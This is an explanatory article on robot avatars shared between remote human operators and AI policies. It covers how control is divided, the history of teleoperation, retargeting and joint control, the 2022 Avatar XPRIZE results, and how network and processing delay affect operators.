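# Robot avatars shared by remote operators and AI: control, delay and responsibility

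## What a shared robot avatar is and how its control can be divided

A robot avatar is a robot through which a distant person, called the operator, perceives and acts. It may be a humanoid, a single arm on a bench, a vehicle or a drone. Its cameras and other sensors send the operator pictures, sound and sometimes touch, and the operator sends back commands that move the robot. This kind of remote control with feedback is called teleoperation, and people have used it to handle radioactive material since the 1940s. Many avatars now also have software that can move them without an operator. A given movement may then come from the operator, the software or a mixture of both, and someone standing next to the robot may not be able to tell which.

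The example for most of what follows is a humanoid robot in a kitchen that has to move a used glass from the table to the dishwasher. An operator in another city wears a headset that shows the view from the robot's cameras, and holds a controller in each hand. A computer in the robot's body runs an AI trained to clear tables using recordings of people doing it. Both the operator and the AI can move the robot's right hand.

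### The parts of the system

When the operator reaches for the glass, the interface (here the headset and hand controllers) measures the position of the operator's hand, and the network link carries the measurement to the robot. The robot-side controller, a fast and simple program, calculates how far each joint must turn and drives the motors. The AI also sends requests to this controller. A safety layer between all requests and the motors limits speed and force, and can stop the arm whether the operator or the AI requested the movement.

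In *Human Factors in Space Telepresence*, written for NASA, Akin, Howard and Oliveira (1983) divided a teleoperation system into four elements: the task, the mechanical parts of the manipulator, its control system and the human in charge. They also foresaw a semi-autonomous robot loosely controlled by a supervisor, at the far end of a continuum that began with hand tools. But their list has no separate element for a second source of commands, which the kitchen robot has.

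One reason to add a second source of control is that a robot arm has more degrees of freedom than a joystick can command at once. A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a thing can move. A glass held in the air has six, since it can shift along three directions and turn about three axes. A hinge joint supplies one, so an arm needs at least six such joints to bring the glass to any position and tilt within its reach, and the fingers add more. A joystick offers only two or three. Early assistive systems therefore made the user switch between modes, for example to move the base of the arm and then to rotate the wrist. According to *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review of assistive robotics, frequent switching drastically slows the work and tires the user. Software that controls some of the degrees of freedom removes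 much of that burden.

The software is usually a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a worded instruction, such as "put the glass in the dishwasher", and outputs robot movements. Many such policies output an action chunk, a short run of movements predicted at once. A chunk might contain fifty successive hand positions, which an arm that takes fifty positions a second completes in one second. If an operator sharing the arm pushes left halfway through the chunk, the robot may drop the remaining movements, finish them first, or add the push to them. Designers have to choose among these responses in advance.

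### Four ways to divide control

Authority is the power to determine what the robot does at a given moment. In direct teleoperation, the operator has full authority within the limits set by the safety layer. The robot's hand copies the operator's hand, so if the operator's hand shakes, a glass held by the robot shakes too. The AI may be running, but its output isn't used to control the robot.

Under shared control, human and machine commands are combined at the same moment. The operator steers the glass towards the dishwasher, the policy steers too, and the hand follows some combination of the two. The rule that sets how much each command counts is called arbitration, and it can be as simple as a weighted average. It can also split the work by degree of freedom, so the operator might carry the glass across the room while the policy keeps it upright. Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues call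 this divisible control in their review *Shared Control/Autonomy* (2026). In one of their examples, the person commands four degrees of freedom during a grasp and the robot infers the rest of the hand's orientation.

In traded control, the operator and the AI take turns having full control. The AI picks up the glass and carries it over. The lower rack is crowded with wine glasses, so the operator takes control of the hand, finds a gap, sets the glass down and returns control to the AI. Each switch of control, in either direction, is called a handover.

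In supervisory control the person gives goals or approvals and the machine carries them out. The operator selects the glass on a screen, selects the dishwasher, and watches. Every movement of the arm comes from the policy. (Companies that run driverless cars speak of remote assistance when a person sends advice or approval to a vehicle that keeps control of its own movements.)

*Telerobotics*, a handbook chapter by Niemeyer, Preusche and colleagues (2016), describes a spectrum with direct control at one end, supervisory control at the other and shared control between them. It notes that control systems in practice often include parts of all three. Handling the glass could easily involve all four arrangements within half a minute.

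The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Hagenow and colleagues report one proposal to use "shared control" when the human adjusts the level of autonomy by hand and "shared autonomy" when the system adjusts it automatically. Few people seem to have adopted it, and their own review uses the terms interchangeably. Their count of shared-control papers also includes work on traded and supervisory control. The review of assistive robotics also treats the two terms as synonyms, but it defines arbitration as a choice of how to "blend or switch", which includes turn-taking. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) likewise treats shared autonomy as partly a matter of how authority is allocated over time. The abstract of *Supervisory control of remote manipulation: A preliminary evaluation* describes supervisory control as one "where control is traded between man and computer", which merges two of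 the four categories.

From here on, "shared control" and "shared autonomy" both refer only to combining human and machine commands at the same moment. "Traded control" means that the human and machine take turns, and "supervisory control" means that the human gives the machine goals. These terms may differ from those in the original papers.

### Where the arrangements came from

Teleoperation began as direct control. In the 1940s and 1950s, Raymond Goertz built pairs of linked arms so that people could handle radioactive material from behind a shielded wall. The operator moved one arm and the other copied it. This works across a wall, but the signal delay makes it work badly when the far arm is on the Moon. That delay was the main reason Ferrell and Sheridan proposed supervisory control in *IEEE Spectrum* (1967). A computer at the remote site would make the routine decisions, while a person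 would set it one subgoal after another, adjust its settings and make up for its limited judgment. The operator could also guide the remote hand directly if necessary.

They also saw that an operator would need both "analogic" commands, which are hand movements that resemble the desired movement, and "symbolic" commands, which are typed in a formal language. The kitchen operator has both, but the symbolic commands are now in ordinary English.

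Shared control came next. Hagenow and colleagues trace the term to the early 1970s, in work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory on what its designers called an autonomous control subsystem. *A Computer-Based Learning System for Remote Manipulator Control* (Freedy, Hull and colleagues, 1971) describes such a subsystem, which supplemented the operator's commands. It learned by observing the operator, using conditional probabilities to build a decision rule based on what the operator usually did in a given state of the arm and its surroundings. This resembles a modern policy trained on human demonstrations, though the statistics were far cruder. *Learning control systems using computer with application to remote manipulation* (Freedy, Weltman and Lyman, 1972) lists the intended uses in space as space stations, the repair of unmanned spacecraft and the exploration of the Moon and planets.

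The term "shared autonomy" arrived some twenty years later with ROTEX, a German experiment that flew on the Space Shuttle Columbia in 1993. Hirzinger, Heindl and colleagues (1992) used the term in the title of their paper, *Multisensory shared autonomy*. ROTEX was a small six-axis arm inside a laboratory rack, with many sensors in its gripper. *ROTEX (1988–1993)*, an account by the German space agency DLR, lists four modes of operation. The arm could run a program prepared on the ground. An astronaut on board could control it while watching a stereo monitor. An operator on the ground could control it with machine help and a computer graphic that predicted its motion. People on the ground could also teach it a task in simulation, which the arm then carried out in orbit using its own sensors.

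Its best-known feat was catching a free-floating object despite a communication delay of five to seven seconds. Fagerer and colleagues (1994) describe a combined human and robotic team in which people on the ground made decisions and controlled the robot manually from a distance, while a network of computers performed a fully automatic grasp. DLR calls the catch autonomous, yet its control loop ran through the ground station. So the split between human and automatic control need not match the split between remote and on-board control. In the kitchen, too, the AI might run in a data centre while the person ready to press the stop button stands by the sink.

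Earlier shared-control systems often relied on a planned path or a fixed list of possible goals, and adjusted one or the other to fit the operator's input. VLAs are trained on large collections of human demonstrations and can attempt tasks that nobody listed for them. Hagenow and colleagues note that several early general-purpose models, including OpenVLA, Octo and π0 (all from 2024), take one instruction in words at the start and then run with no further human input, which is a minimal form of supervisory control. Later systems let a person correct the robot in words partway through a task, or guide the policy with a sketch or a push. Hagenow and colleagues still judge the autonomy of such models brittle, particularly in places unlike those in the training data, and see this as a reason to keep a person connected.

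### Goal, movement, handover, stop

We can describe how control of a shared robot avatar is divided by saying who sets the goal, who makes the movement, who decides when to transfer control, and who can stop the robot.

The four arrangements mostly answer the question about movement, and are less clear about who sets the goal. In supervisory control, the operator may pick the glass, or the resident may ask for a clear table and the operator merely approves the robot's plan. In shared control, it is harder to tell who sets the goal. Many systems infer it from the path of the operator's hand and then assist towards it. If the operator was reaching for the mug beside the glass and the policy pulls the hand to the glass, the software has in effect set the goal for as long as the pull prevails, although the operator never stopped steering.

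"Traded control" means that the two sides take turns, but it also leaves open who ends a turn. The operator may press a button, or the software may signal for help when its measured confidence drops. The designers may also have fixed the moment in advance, so that the operator always does the loading and the AI always does the carrying. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) describes systems that continually work out who should lead and who should assist, based on how informative and reliable the human's and the robot's inputs are. In such a system, the operator may have authority over the robot's hand for most of the afternoon but no say over when that authority ends.

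None of the four definitions covers stopping the robot, and the ability to stop it doesn't always come with control. An operator with full direct control can't stop the robot remotely if the link has failed, while a resident with no control over the arm may have a red stop button on the wall.

People often describe robots of this sort as having a "human in the loop", which means only that a person is connected to the machine somewhere. The phrase leaves open who sets the goal, who controls the movement, who decides on a handover and who can stop the robot. It also doesn't specify which loop the person is in. Ferrell and Sheridan drew three in 1967: one through the computer at the remote site, one through the person, and one connecting the person to a local computer that simulates the distant machine. Suppose an operator chooses a glass for a kitchen robot to pick up, and a minute later the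 glass starts to slip. The robot's sensors register the slip and its control policy tightens the grip, in a loop that runs entirely inside the robot. The operator is in a different, slower loop. A company could truthfully say that this robot has a human in the loop whether the operator moves every finger or approves one plan every ten minutes.

### How much testing lies behind the research

The review by Hagenow and colleagues gives the best available picture of what researchers in this area build and how they check it. Hagenow and colleagues found 405 papers from 2020 to 2024 in three leading robotics venues that mentioned shared control or shared autonomy, and kept the 195 that implemented it. The most common applications were assistive robots (49 papers) and general manipulation, such as picking things up and placing them (46), followed by medical robots (35). Joysticks, keyboards and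 similar devices were the most common input. Virtual or augmented reality, which the kitchen operator uses, appeared in only nine papers, and language models in three, all from 2024.

The reviewers also sorted the 195 papers by the main benefit to the human. In 111, the machine improves the person's input by refining a rough or imperfect command. Another 43 aimed to reduce the input the person has to give, 31 to free the person's time, and 10 to let one person do more with several robots. Most of this research therefore concerns the robot's movement, and much less concerns who decides on a handover of control, a question that arises mainly in the work on freeing the person's time.

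User testing was limited. Forty-one of the papers, about a fifth, had fewer than two participants, which typically means no user study or an informal demonstration by the researchers. Among the studies with more than two, the median was ten participants. Most experiments lasted under an hour. The most common measure was NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that scores how demanding a task felt. Tasks and other measures varied so much that the papers are difficult to compare.

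Some of the small studies used surgeons or other experts, who are hard to recruit. The search also left out the main conference on human–robot interaction, which probably has larger user studies, so the median may be lower than that of the field as a whole. Ten people can also be enough to show that a form of assistance makes a task faster or less tiring, if the effect is large.

Small, short experiments are not enough to detect rare failures. If ten operators each take over from the AI once and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, ten successes in a row would occur about one time in twenty. Short sessions also miss slower changes. Hagenow and colleagues imagine a robot that is very good at making coffee and terrible at making tea, whose owner gradually settles for coffee. The owner would still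 choose the drink every morning, and an experiment lasting under an hour would not detect the change.

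## From the operator's movements to the robot's movements

In direct teleoperation the robot's hand copies the operator's hand, but software still produces a good part of every movement, even when the AI that clears tables is switched off. The robot's body differs from the operator's, so the position of the operator's hand doesn't determine how far the robot should bend its elbow, lean at the waist or shift its feet. A program has to work these out many times a second.

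### Measuring the operator

The kitchen operator's headset and two hand controllers give the computer three poses, each a position and an orientation. *SPOT* (Fang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid system that tracks only these poses. No sensor measures the operator's torso, so a small neural network estimates which way the torso faces from recent head and hand movements. The operator uses a joystick to make the robot walk. *Teleopit* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that measures more of the operator's body. Its headset and ankle trackers supply a skeleton of 24 body joints, plus 26 points on each hand, 60 times a second. Other systems use a suit fitted with motion sensors.

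Cameras and suits can't push back on the operator. An exoskeleton (a jointed frame strapped to the arm or hand) can if it has motors or brakes. So can a leader arm, which the operator holds and moves, as with Goertz's linked arms. The operator then feels resistance when the robot's hand meets the dishwasher door. But this equipment is heavier, needs more calibration and restricts the operator's movement.

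### Fitting the movement to another body

Retargeting converts a human pose into one that suits a robot with different proportions. The simplest method copies the angle of each human joint to the matching robot joint. According to *Make Tracking Easy* (2026), this leaves the robot's feet floating above the floor or sunk into it, and its hands drift away from where they should be. For example, if the robot's forearm is shorter than the operator's, the same elbow angle leaves its hand short of the glass it is meant to grasp.

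Many systems therefore scale positions instead of copying angles. Fang and colleagues place each robot hand by this rule:

robot hand = robot shoulder + (robot arm length ÷ human arm length) × (human hand − human shoulder)

Suppose the operator's arm is 70 cm long and the robot's is 49 cm, a ratio of 0.7. When the operator reaches 50 cm forward, the robot reaches 35 cm. The movement keeps its shape, but the distances between hands and objects change. If the operator's hands are 30 cm apart, the robot's may be only 23 cm apart, and the operator has to notice this on the screen and correct it.

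Scaling a whole body is harder. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) traces most of the errors in earlier methods to the scaling step, and proposes a method, GMR, that scales different parts of the body by different amounts. *RoboMoCap* (2026) compared GMR with two other methods on a humanoid with 29 joints. All three put a joint within about half a degree of its limit in more than 70 per cent of frames. GMR also put part of the robot more than 5 mm below the floor in 72.5 per cent of frames. These were calculated poses for varied human movements, and a controller still has to turn such poses into movements a real robot can make.

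### From a hand position to joint angles

Inverse kinematics is the calculation of joint angles that put the hand in a given pose. Take a flat arm with two links, each 30 cm long. To hold its wrist 42 cm from its shoulder, the angle E inside the elbow must satisfy

cos E = (30² + 30² − 42²) ÷ (2 × 30 × 30) = 0.02

so E is about 89 degrees. The elbow could point to either side, which gives two solutions. At 60 cm the arm is straight, and beyond that there is no solution at all.

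Many humanoid arms have seven joints, one more than a hand pose requires, so infinitely many arm positions can give the same hand pose. A person can likewise keep a palm flat on a table while swinging the elbow. In *Understanding Whole-Body Robot Teleoperation Strategies Under Diverse Task Objectives and Constraints* (Lin, Chen and Huang, 2026), people did home-care tasks through a wheeled robot with two seven-joint arms. The system sent the solver only the pose of each hand controller, so the software chose the elbow position. In *Evaluating Lightweight Contact Feedback in Dual-Operator Collaborative Humanoid Teleoperation* (Graves, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the headset's cameras tracked the operator's shoulder, elbow and wrist, and the solver used all three. In a crowded cupboard, an operator can directly move the robot's elbow away from a row of glasses only if the system tracks the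 operator's own elbow.

### Keeping the robot upright

The robots used by Graves and colleagues knelt on platforms with their shins strapped down, and their legs and waists stayed fixed. A standing humanoid needs whole-body control, which coordinates all the joints so that the hands follow the operator while the feet keep the robot upright. Copying the operator's posture isn't enough, because the robot's weight is distributed differently and a lean that is safe for the operator could topple it.

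Wu and colleagues use a learned controller that takes in the operator's retargeted pose, the robot's joint angles, joint speeds and tilt, and a record of the last ten time steps. Fifty times a second, it outputs a target for each of 29 joints, and a simpler controller drives the motors towards those targets 200 times a second. The researchers trained the learned controller in simulation, rewarding it when the robot matched the human movement and stayed upright, and penalizing it when the robot exceeded its joint limits or hit itself. They also applied random pushes every four to six seconds to teach it to recover. The robot will depart from the operator's pose if the controller has learned that another movement is more likely to keep it standing.

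This is a policy, although it has no information about glasses or dishwashers. A free-standing humanoid is therefore always under a form of shared control, in which the operator guides the hands and software handles balance. *Analysis and Perspectives on the ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition* (Hauser, Watson and colleagues, 2024) reports this arrangement in every legged or self-balancing robot in the final of that contest for robot avatars, which ended in 2022.

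Designers also build in smaller changes to the operator's commands. The controller of the *Fauna Sprout* (2026) humanoid maps the operator's height range, from crouching to standing, onto the range that the robot can safely use. Lin and colleagues halved the speed of their robot's wheels whenever an arm reached out more than 70 cm or the torso rose above a set height, even if the operator was commanding full speed.

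### Absolute and relative mapping

Under absolute mapping, each position of the operator's hand corresponds to one position of the robot's hand, so when the operator's hand returns to a place, the robot's does too. The mapping is easy to learn, but the operator's own reach and the scale of the mapping limit how far the robot's hand can go.

Relative mapping transmits changes in the operator's hand position. The operator holds a button to move the robot and releases it to bring their hand back to a comfortable place before pressing again, as you would lift a computer mouse at the edge of a desk. Lin and colleagues used this method for the robot's arms. It lets an operator work from a chair in a small room, but the robot's movement pauses at every release.

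*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (AGIBOT's Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) recommends absolute mapping for long, continuous movements and relative mapping for small workspaces or operators who often shift position. AGIBOT builds and sells humanoid robots and systems for teleoperating them, so it has a commercial interest in the results. It also has unusual experience, with more than 200,000 hours of recorded robot work. The team ran timed trials on several other design choices, but based its mapping advice on that experience and on replays of recordings.

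### Moving several body parts at once

One of these trials compared three ways to control a mobile robot with two arms. In the first, the operator controlled every body part with the hand controllers, switching between modes. In the second, inverse kinematics used the positions of the hands and head to calculate how far the waist should bend. The third also used the headset to move the robot's head and wheeled base. The team ran each version 30 times on each of two tasks.

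The median time to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot fell from 35.7 seconds to 26.7 and then to 16.7, a total reduction of 53 per cent. The median time to wipe two spots on a table fell from 27.0 seconds to 19.3 and then to 15.3, a total reduction of 43 per cent. Nine of the 19 seconds saved on the floor task, and about two-thirds of the saving on the wiping task, came when the operator gave up direct control of the waist to software. The usual explanation, that people work faster when they can move several body parts at once, therefore accounts for only part of the improvement.

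Practice also had a large effect. In separate work at a screen, six operators started at about 180 to 400 successful items an hour and reached 790 to 1,030 after five to seven weeks. The AGIBOT team observed that beginners tend to move one body part at a time, while experienced operators move several at once.

### Stiff and compliant control

A robot arm also needs a rule for what to do when something blocks its hand. Stiff position control pushes hard towards the commanded position. Compliant control lets the hand give way, as if a spring connected it to that position:

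force = stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

A dishwasher door can only swing around its hinge. If the operator's hand strays 3 cm from that arc, a controller with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per metre makes the robot's arm exert 90 newtons on the door, roughly the weight of a 9 kg object. With a stiffness of 500, the arm exerts only 15 newtons, and the door still opens. A real controller also adds a damping term so that the arm doesn't bounce.

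The AGIBOT team tested both kinds of control on four tasks, with an experienced operator for each task and 30 trials of each kind. The peak forces below come from representative recordings and aren't averages over the trials.

| Task | Success, compliant | Success, stiff | Peak force, compliant | Peak force, stiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 100% | 100% | 12.1 N | 11.2 N |
| Opening a door | 100% | 83.3% | 34.6 N | 120.5 N |
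| Wiping a whiteboard | 100% | 80% | 29.2 N | 94.4 N |
| Carrying a box in two hands | 100% | 86.7% | 32.7 N (left), 25.7 N (right) | 72.6 N (left), 85.3 N (right) |

On box carrying alone, stiff control failed four times and compliant control never did, a difference that could be due to chance. Over the three contact tasks together, stiff control failed 15 times in 90 and compliant control never failed, which is much less likely to be chance. Thirty successes in a row on one task are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, and other operators may get different results from the one skilled operator tested.

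Compliance also makes the hand's position less accurate. With a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, an unexpected load of 10 newtons, about the weight of a full one-litre bottle, pulls the hand 2 cm below its target unless the controller compensates. The AGIBOT team therefore recommends stiff control where position matters and contact is light. By its count, 18.5 per cent of its recorded hours clearly needed compliance, and another 38.7 per cent would have benefited from it.

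### The Avatar XPRIZE of 2022

The ANA Avatar XPRIZE, sponsored by All Nippon Airways, gives the best record of what complete systems could do a few years ago. Seventeen teams reached the final in Long Beach, California, in November 2022. According to *The $10 Million ANA Avatar XPRIZE Competition Advanced Immersive Telepresence Systems* (Behnke, Adams and Locke, 2023), the robots had 25 minutes to complete ten tasks in order: travel to a desk, introduce the operator, repeat the mission instructions, throw a switch, cross the arena, pick out a heavy canister, fit it into a slot, follow a narrow path, use a power drill, and find a rough stone by touch alone. Judges operated the robots after 45 minutes of training, and *Robust Immersive Telepresence and Mobile Telemanipulation* (2023) records that teams couldn't help the judges during a run.

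Four teams finished the course. NimbRo, from the University of Bonn, won in 5 minutes 50 seconds, ahead of Pollen Robotics (10:50), Team Northeastern (21:09) and AVATRINA (24:47). NimbRo's robot had two seven-joint arms with five-fingered hands on a wheeled base. The operator's hands sat in exoskeletons attached to two more arms of the same model, which measured movement and returned force. A foot control drove the wheels. Behnke and colleagues judge the winning pace, about 35 seconds a task, to be not much slower than a person doing the tasks directly. (Behnke heads the laboratory that won.)

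Most systems did much worse. The twelve best teams completed the drill task in only 42 per cent of their runs and found the stone in 25 per cent, partly because time ran out. In 32 per cent of test runs the robot took a long time to start moving, and network faults were the largest cause of failure. Two teams tried to make their robots walk on two legs, and neither succeeded.

Teams whose equipment gave force feedback to the operator's arm scored about three task points more than teams without it. Hauser and colleagues doubt that force feedback explains all of the difference, because those teams also received better ratings for vision and sound. They may simply have been better prepared.

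### Sight

Walking has clearly improved since 2022. Fang and colleagues had ten operators, seven of them novices, steer a humanoid robot to a wall and flip a light switch. With the SPOT display, the operators succeeded in all 200 trials. The task is far shorter than the XPRIZE course, so completion times aren't comparable, but the robot had to turn, walk and then use its hand precisely.

The same experiments measured how much poor vision slows operators. SPOT shows a wide image from two fisheye cameras, one for each eye, and keeps the image steady when the robot turns. With all these features, operators retrieved two objects from opposite sides of the robot in 9.8 seconds on average. Without a separate image for each eye, they needed 14.0 seconds because they misjudged depth and had to grasp again. A narrow view raised the time to 14.1 seconds because one object was often out of sight. Removing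 the stabilisation made little difference to this task, but it raised the time for the light switch from 11.5 to 18.4 seconds.

Operators can judge depth without a headset. Team Northeastern came third in the XPRIZE with ordinary screens and a single main camera view. Its robot projected laser lines onto the scene to show how far forward its grippers were.

Software can also correct the operator's misjudgments. Ubergizmo's *Honda Demonstrates Its AI-Assisted Avatar Robot at CEATEC 2026* (2026) describes a robot whose AI uses the operator's eye and hand movements to estimate which object they intend to grasp and how, then adjusts the position and angle of the robot's hand. The reporter could not confirm which of these functions were running in the demonstration.

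### Touch

Touch was the weakest part of the XPRIZE semifinals, where the best 20 teams earned only 54 per cent of the points available for it. According to *Semantic Haptic Feedback Enhances Dexterous Robotic Teleoperation* (2026), most industrial systems still do not return force to the operator, because the hardware is expensive and even a short delay can make the control loop unstable.

Vibration is a cheaper substitute. Graves and colleagues had 16 pairs of operators use two humanoids to lift and turn over a crate. When a robot finger made contact, the operator's glove vibrated on the matching finger. All 32 people ranked vibration above sound cues, but the researchers detected no improvement in completion time or failures over video alone. The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 45 per cent or more in completion time, so vibration may still have a smaller, useful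 effect.

*The Missing Touch* (Kota, Reardon and Colgate, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a display that raised up to 32 small bumps under the operator's fingertip, in the same pattern as the contact on the robot's finger. Compared with force feedback alone, the display cut the average time by 46 per cent when 12 people pressed one of two adjacent buttons, and by 33 per cent when 10 people rolled a peg. Nobody could see the buttons or the peg, whereas the crate lifters could watch and talk to each other, and this probably explains much of the difference in effect. The device also moved in only two directions, so it is much simpler than a humanoid hand.

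### Reach

Even with good feedback, an operator can't grasp the glass properly if the robot's hand can't reach it at the right angle. The AGIBOT team studied computer models of 25 two-armed robots, testing 64 hand directions at each position. In a vertical slice through the shoulder, the humanoid design could reach 55 per cent of positions but, on average, only 41 per cent of the directions. Arms mounted on a table could reach 91 per cent of positions and 75 per cent of directions. Letting the shoulder move by 15 cm made the reachable area 3.4 to 5.5 times larger, which helps explain why control of the waist saved so much time. The models ignored collisions and the weight of the arm, so real robots will do somewhat worse. Operators often work around these limits by taking detours, and policies trained on their recordings copy those detours.

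### Fatigue

Wearing a headset is still uncomfortable. The AGIBOT team recorded nine sessions with each type of display. Discomfort began after a mean of about 62 minutes at an ordinary screen, 63 at a 3D screen and 19 in a VR headset. The team excluded four sessions as outliers, two with the headset (3 and 8 minutes) and two with the 3D screen (17 and 25 minutes). Including them lowers the means to about 16 minutes for the headset and 54 for the 3D screen.

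A steadier image seems to make operators more comfortable. Ten people rated comfort at 4.0 out of 5 in SPOT, 1.4 with a conventional headset view and 4.8 with an outside view of the robot. But with the outside view, operators succeeded in only 8 per cent of the light-switch trials. The AGIBOT team recommends screens for long shifts at a fixed station, and headsets for work that requires bending, moving around and searching.

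## Where delay comes from and what it does to control

When the kitchen operator reaches for the glass, the headset shows the robot's hand as it was a fraction of a second ago, and the operator's latest movement hasn't reached the robot yet. Loop delay is the time from the operator's movement until the operator sees its result. Network round-trip time is the part of loop delay spent sending data to the robot's site and back. Papers use "latency" for both and for several other intervals, so two latency figures often can't be compared.

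### The delay budget

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the study by the AGIBOT team, adds up loop delay like this:

loop delay = command transmission + processing + slowest necessary body part + video return

Processing covers filtering, retargeting and inverse kinematics. The body parts respond in parallel, so only the slowest part that the task needs adds to the total delay. Suppose commands take 20 ms to arrive, processing takes 30 ms, the video takes 90 ms to come back, and the arm responds in 60 ms and the waist in 150 ms. If the operator picks up a glass within arm's reach, the loop delay is 200 ms. If the robot has to bend down to the lower rack, the delay is 290 ms, and a faster arm wouldn't shorten it. In the AGIBOT team's experience, the usual bottlenecks are the gripper or hand, the waist and the wheeled base.

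Processing can add much more delay than the time it takes to compute. For example, a filter can smooth out tremor in the operator's hand by averaging recent measurements. If the tracker measures the hand 60 times a second, the average of the last 25 measurements gives roughly the hand's position 12 measurements ago, which is 200 ms. A computer can calculate that average in microseconds. The AGIBOT team found filter settings that ran in under 0.01 ms but made the robot lag by more than 200 ms at some speeds of back-and-forth movement. The team therefore recommends measuring how long the robot takes to respond to a command.

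### Distance and the network

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so each 1,000 km between operator and robot adds at least 10 ms to the round trip. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (Aldousari, Almarzouq and colleagues, 2025) describes five operations in which a surgeon in Shanghai controlled a robot in Kuwait City. The signals' 28,000 km round trip takes at least 140 ms. The measured network round-trip time averaged 164 ms over the last four operations, so better network equipment could have saved at most 24 ms. A straighter cable could have saved more, because the two sites are 6,935 km apart and a direct fibre between them would have a minimum round trip of about 69 ms.

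Over shorter distances, most of the delay comes from processing the video. *Social implementation of a remote surgery system in Japan* describes a field test in which a commercial line connected hospitals 150 km apart. The network round trip took 4 ms on a line with guaranteed capacity, but an event in front of the camera took 92 ms to appear on the surgeon's screen. Nearly all of that time was spent capturing, compressing and displaying the video.

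Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured how long a remotely driven car took to respond to steering and how long its video took to reach the driver. They fixed motion sensors to the remote steering wheel and the car's own, and put a light in front of the car's camera. The two delays together averaged about 500 ms, even though the car was parked and the driving station was in a nearby building. Up to 60 per cent of the total came between the movement of the remote wheel and the movement of the car's wheel.

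### Delay inside the robot

Humanoids have the same problem. *ExtremControl* (2026), a paper from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Carnegie Mellon University, lists the delay between the operator's movement and the robot's for ten earlier systems, not counting the video return. Three of the systems took 178, 185 and 201 ms, and the other seven took between 234 and more than 700 ms.

The researchers didn't have the rival robots, so they estimated each delay from videos the other teams had released. They found the time shift that best matched the robot's hand movements to the operator's. When they tested this method on their own robot, two camera angles gave 55 and 60 ms, compared with 51 ms from motion capture. An error of that size hardly matters for a delay of 400 ms. But a short promotional clip may not show a system's typical delay, so the ranking of systems with similar figures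 is uncertain.

*ExtremControl* traces much of the delay to the way motors follow a moving target. A typical joint controller combines a spring with a damper, as compliant control of the hand does. While the target keeps moving, the damper holds the joint back, and the joint trails behind until the stretched spring pulls hard enough to balance the damper. At a steady speed,

stiffness × gap = damping × speed

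The joint lags behind its target by a time equal to the gap between them divided by the speed. This lag equals damping ÷ stiffness, or 0.2 seconds with the settings used in *ExtremControl*.

A stiffer spring would shorten the lag, but at the cost of larger contact forces. The researchers instead give the controller the target's speed as well as its position. The damper then resists only the difference between the joint's speed and a set fraction of the target's speed. If that fraction is η,

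lag = 0.2 seconds × (1 − η)

With η at 0.9, the lag falls to 20 ms. In this formula, η = 1 would remove the lag completely, but the robot's targets change only 50 times a second, and the researchers calculate that above 0.95 the joint would overshoot between updates. The real saving was about 70 ms, less than the formula suggests, because the learned controller could already make up for part of the lag.

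The complete system took 54 ms from the operator's movement to the robot's when motion-capture cameras tracked the operator, and 64 ms with a VR headset. The joints' lag behind their targets accounted for 46 of the 54 ms, while computing and wired transmission together took less than 2 ms. The legs remain slower than the arms because the controller must first determine whether the operator is starting to walk or only lifting a foot.

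Wu and colleagues later measured delays of about 50 to 150 ms along four paths through their own humanoid system, over Wi-Fi. One of these measurements ended when the calculated hand pose appeared on a display, so it doesn't include the time a physical hand would take to move. A distant operator would also have to wait for the video. Adding the 92 ms video delay from the Japanese test would bring even *ExtremControl*'s 54 ms to a loop delay of nearly 150 ms.

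### What delay does to the operator's movements

Suppose the operator moves a hand towards the glass at 0.5 metres per second, the robot copies the movement at full size, and the loop delay is 200 ms. The hand travels

0.5 m/s × 0.2 s = 0.1 m

or 10 cm, before the operator sees any of the movement. If the operator stops when the picture shows the robot's fingers at the glass, the robot still has to finish the movements already sent, and its hand ends up 10 cm too far forward. The operator's reaction time makes the error larger unless the operator anticipates the stop. At half the speed, the same delay causes an error of only 5 cm, so operators can buy accuracy by slowing down.

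A correction also takes effect late, so the operator may overcorrect and have to come back. *Feasibility of long-range telesurgical robotic radical gastrectomy in a live porcine model* cites an earlier review that found this pattern. The surgeon's instrument took about the usual time to approach its target when the delay was short, but with a longer delay it swung back and forth around the target and the task took longer.

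The AGIBOT team used a simulation to measure how delay slows operators. Operators moved a robot hand to targets at random positions and angles, with ten trials for each combination of target size and delay. For a 2 cm target, the mean time was about 13 seconds with only the simulator's own delay of about 33 ms, 26 seconds with 200 ms added and 62 seconds with 800 ms added. The extra time is roughly 60 times the added delay in both cases, as if the operators had waited out the delay 60 times while correcting the hand's position. A simple pick-and-place task needs far fewer corrections, and each extra 100 ms of gripper delay added only about 200 ms to it, since the gripper opens once and closes once. The team found little to gain from reducing the delay below about 100 ms.

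But for fast tasks, differences in delay below 100 ms may matter. *ExtremControl* delayed the operator's movements by a few steps before passing them to the robot, and ran ten trials of each task at each delay. As before, these figures exclude any delay in sending video back to the operator.

| Delay from operator's movement to robot's | Ping-pong balls returned | Time a ball stayed on the bat | Time to stack cubes |
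|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 ms | 80% | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| About 100 ms | 60% | 3.6 s | 8.3 s |
| About 150 ms | 30% | 1.3 s | 9.5 s |
| About 200 ms | 20% | 1.5 s | 10.1 s |

With only ten trials, the fall from eight returns to six could easily be chance, though the fall from eight to two probably isn't. Stacking cubes took a third longer at 200 ms of delay than at 50 ms. Unlike a ping-pong ball, the cubes stay in place while the operator tries again.

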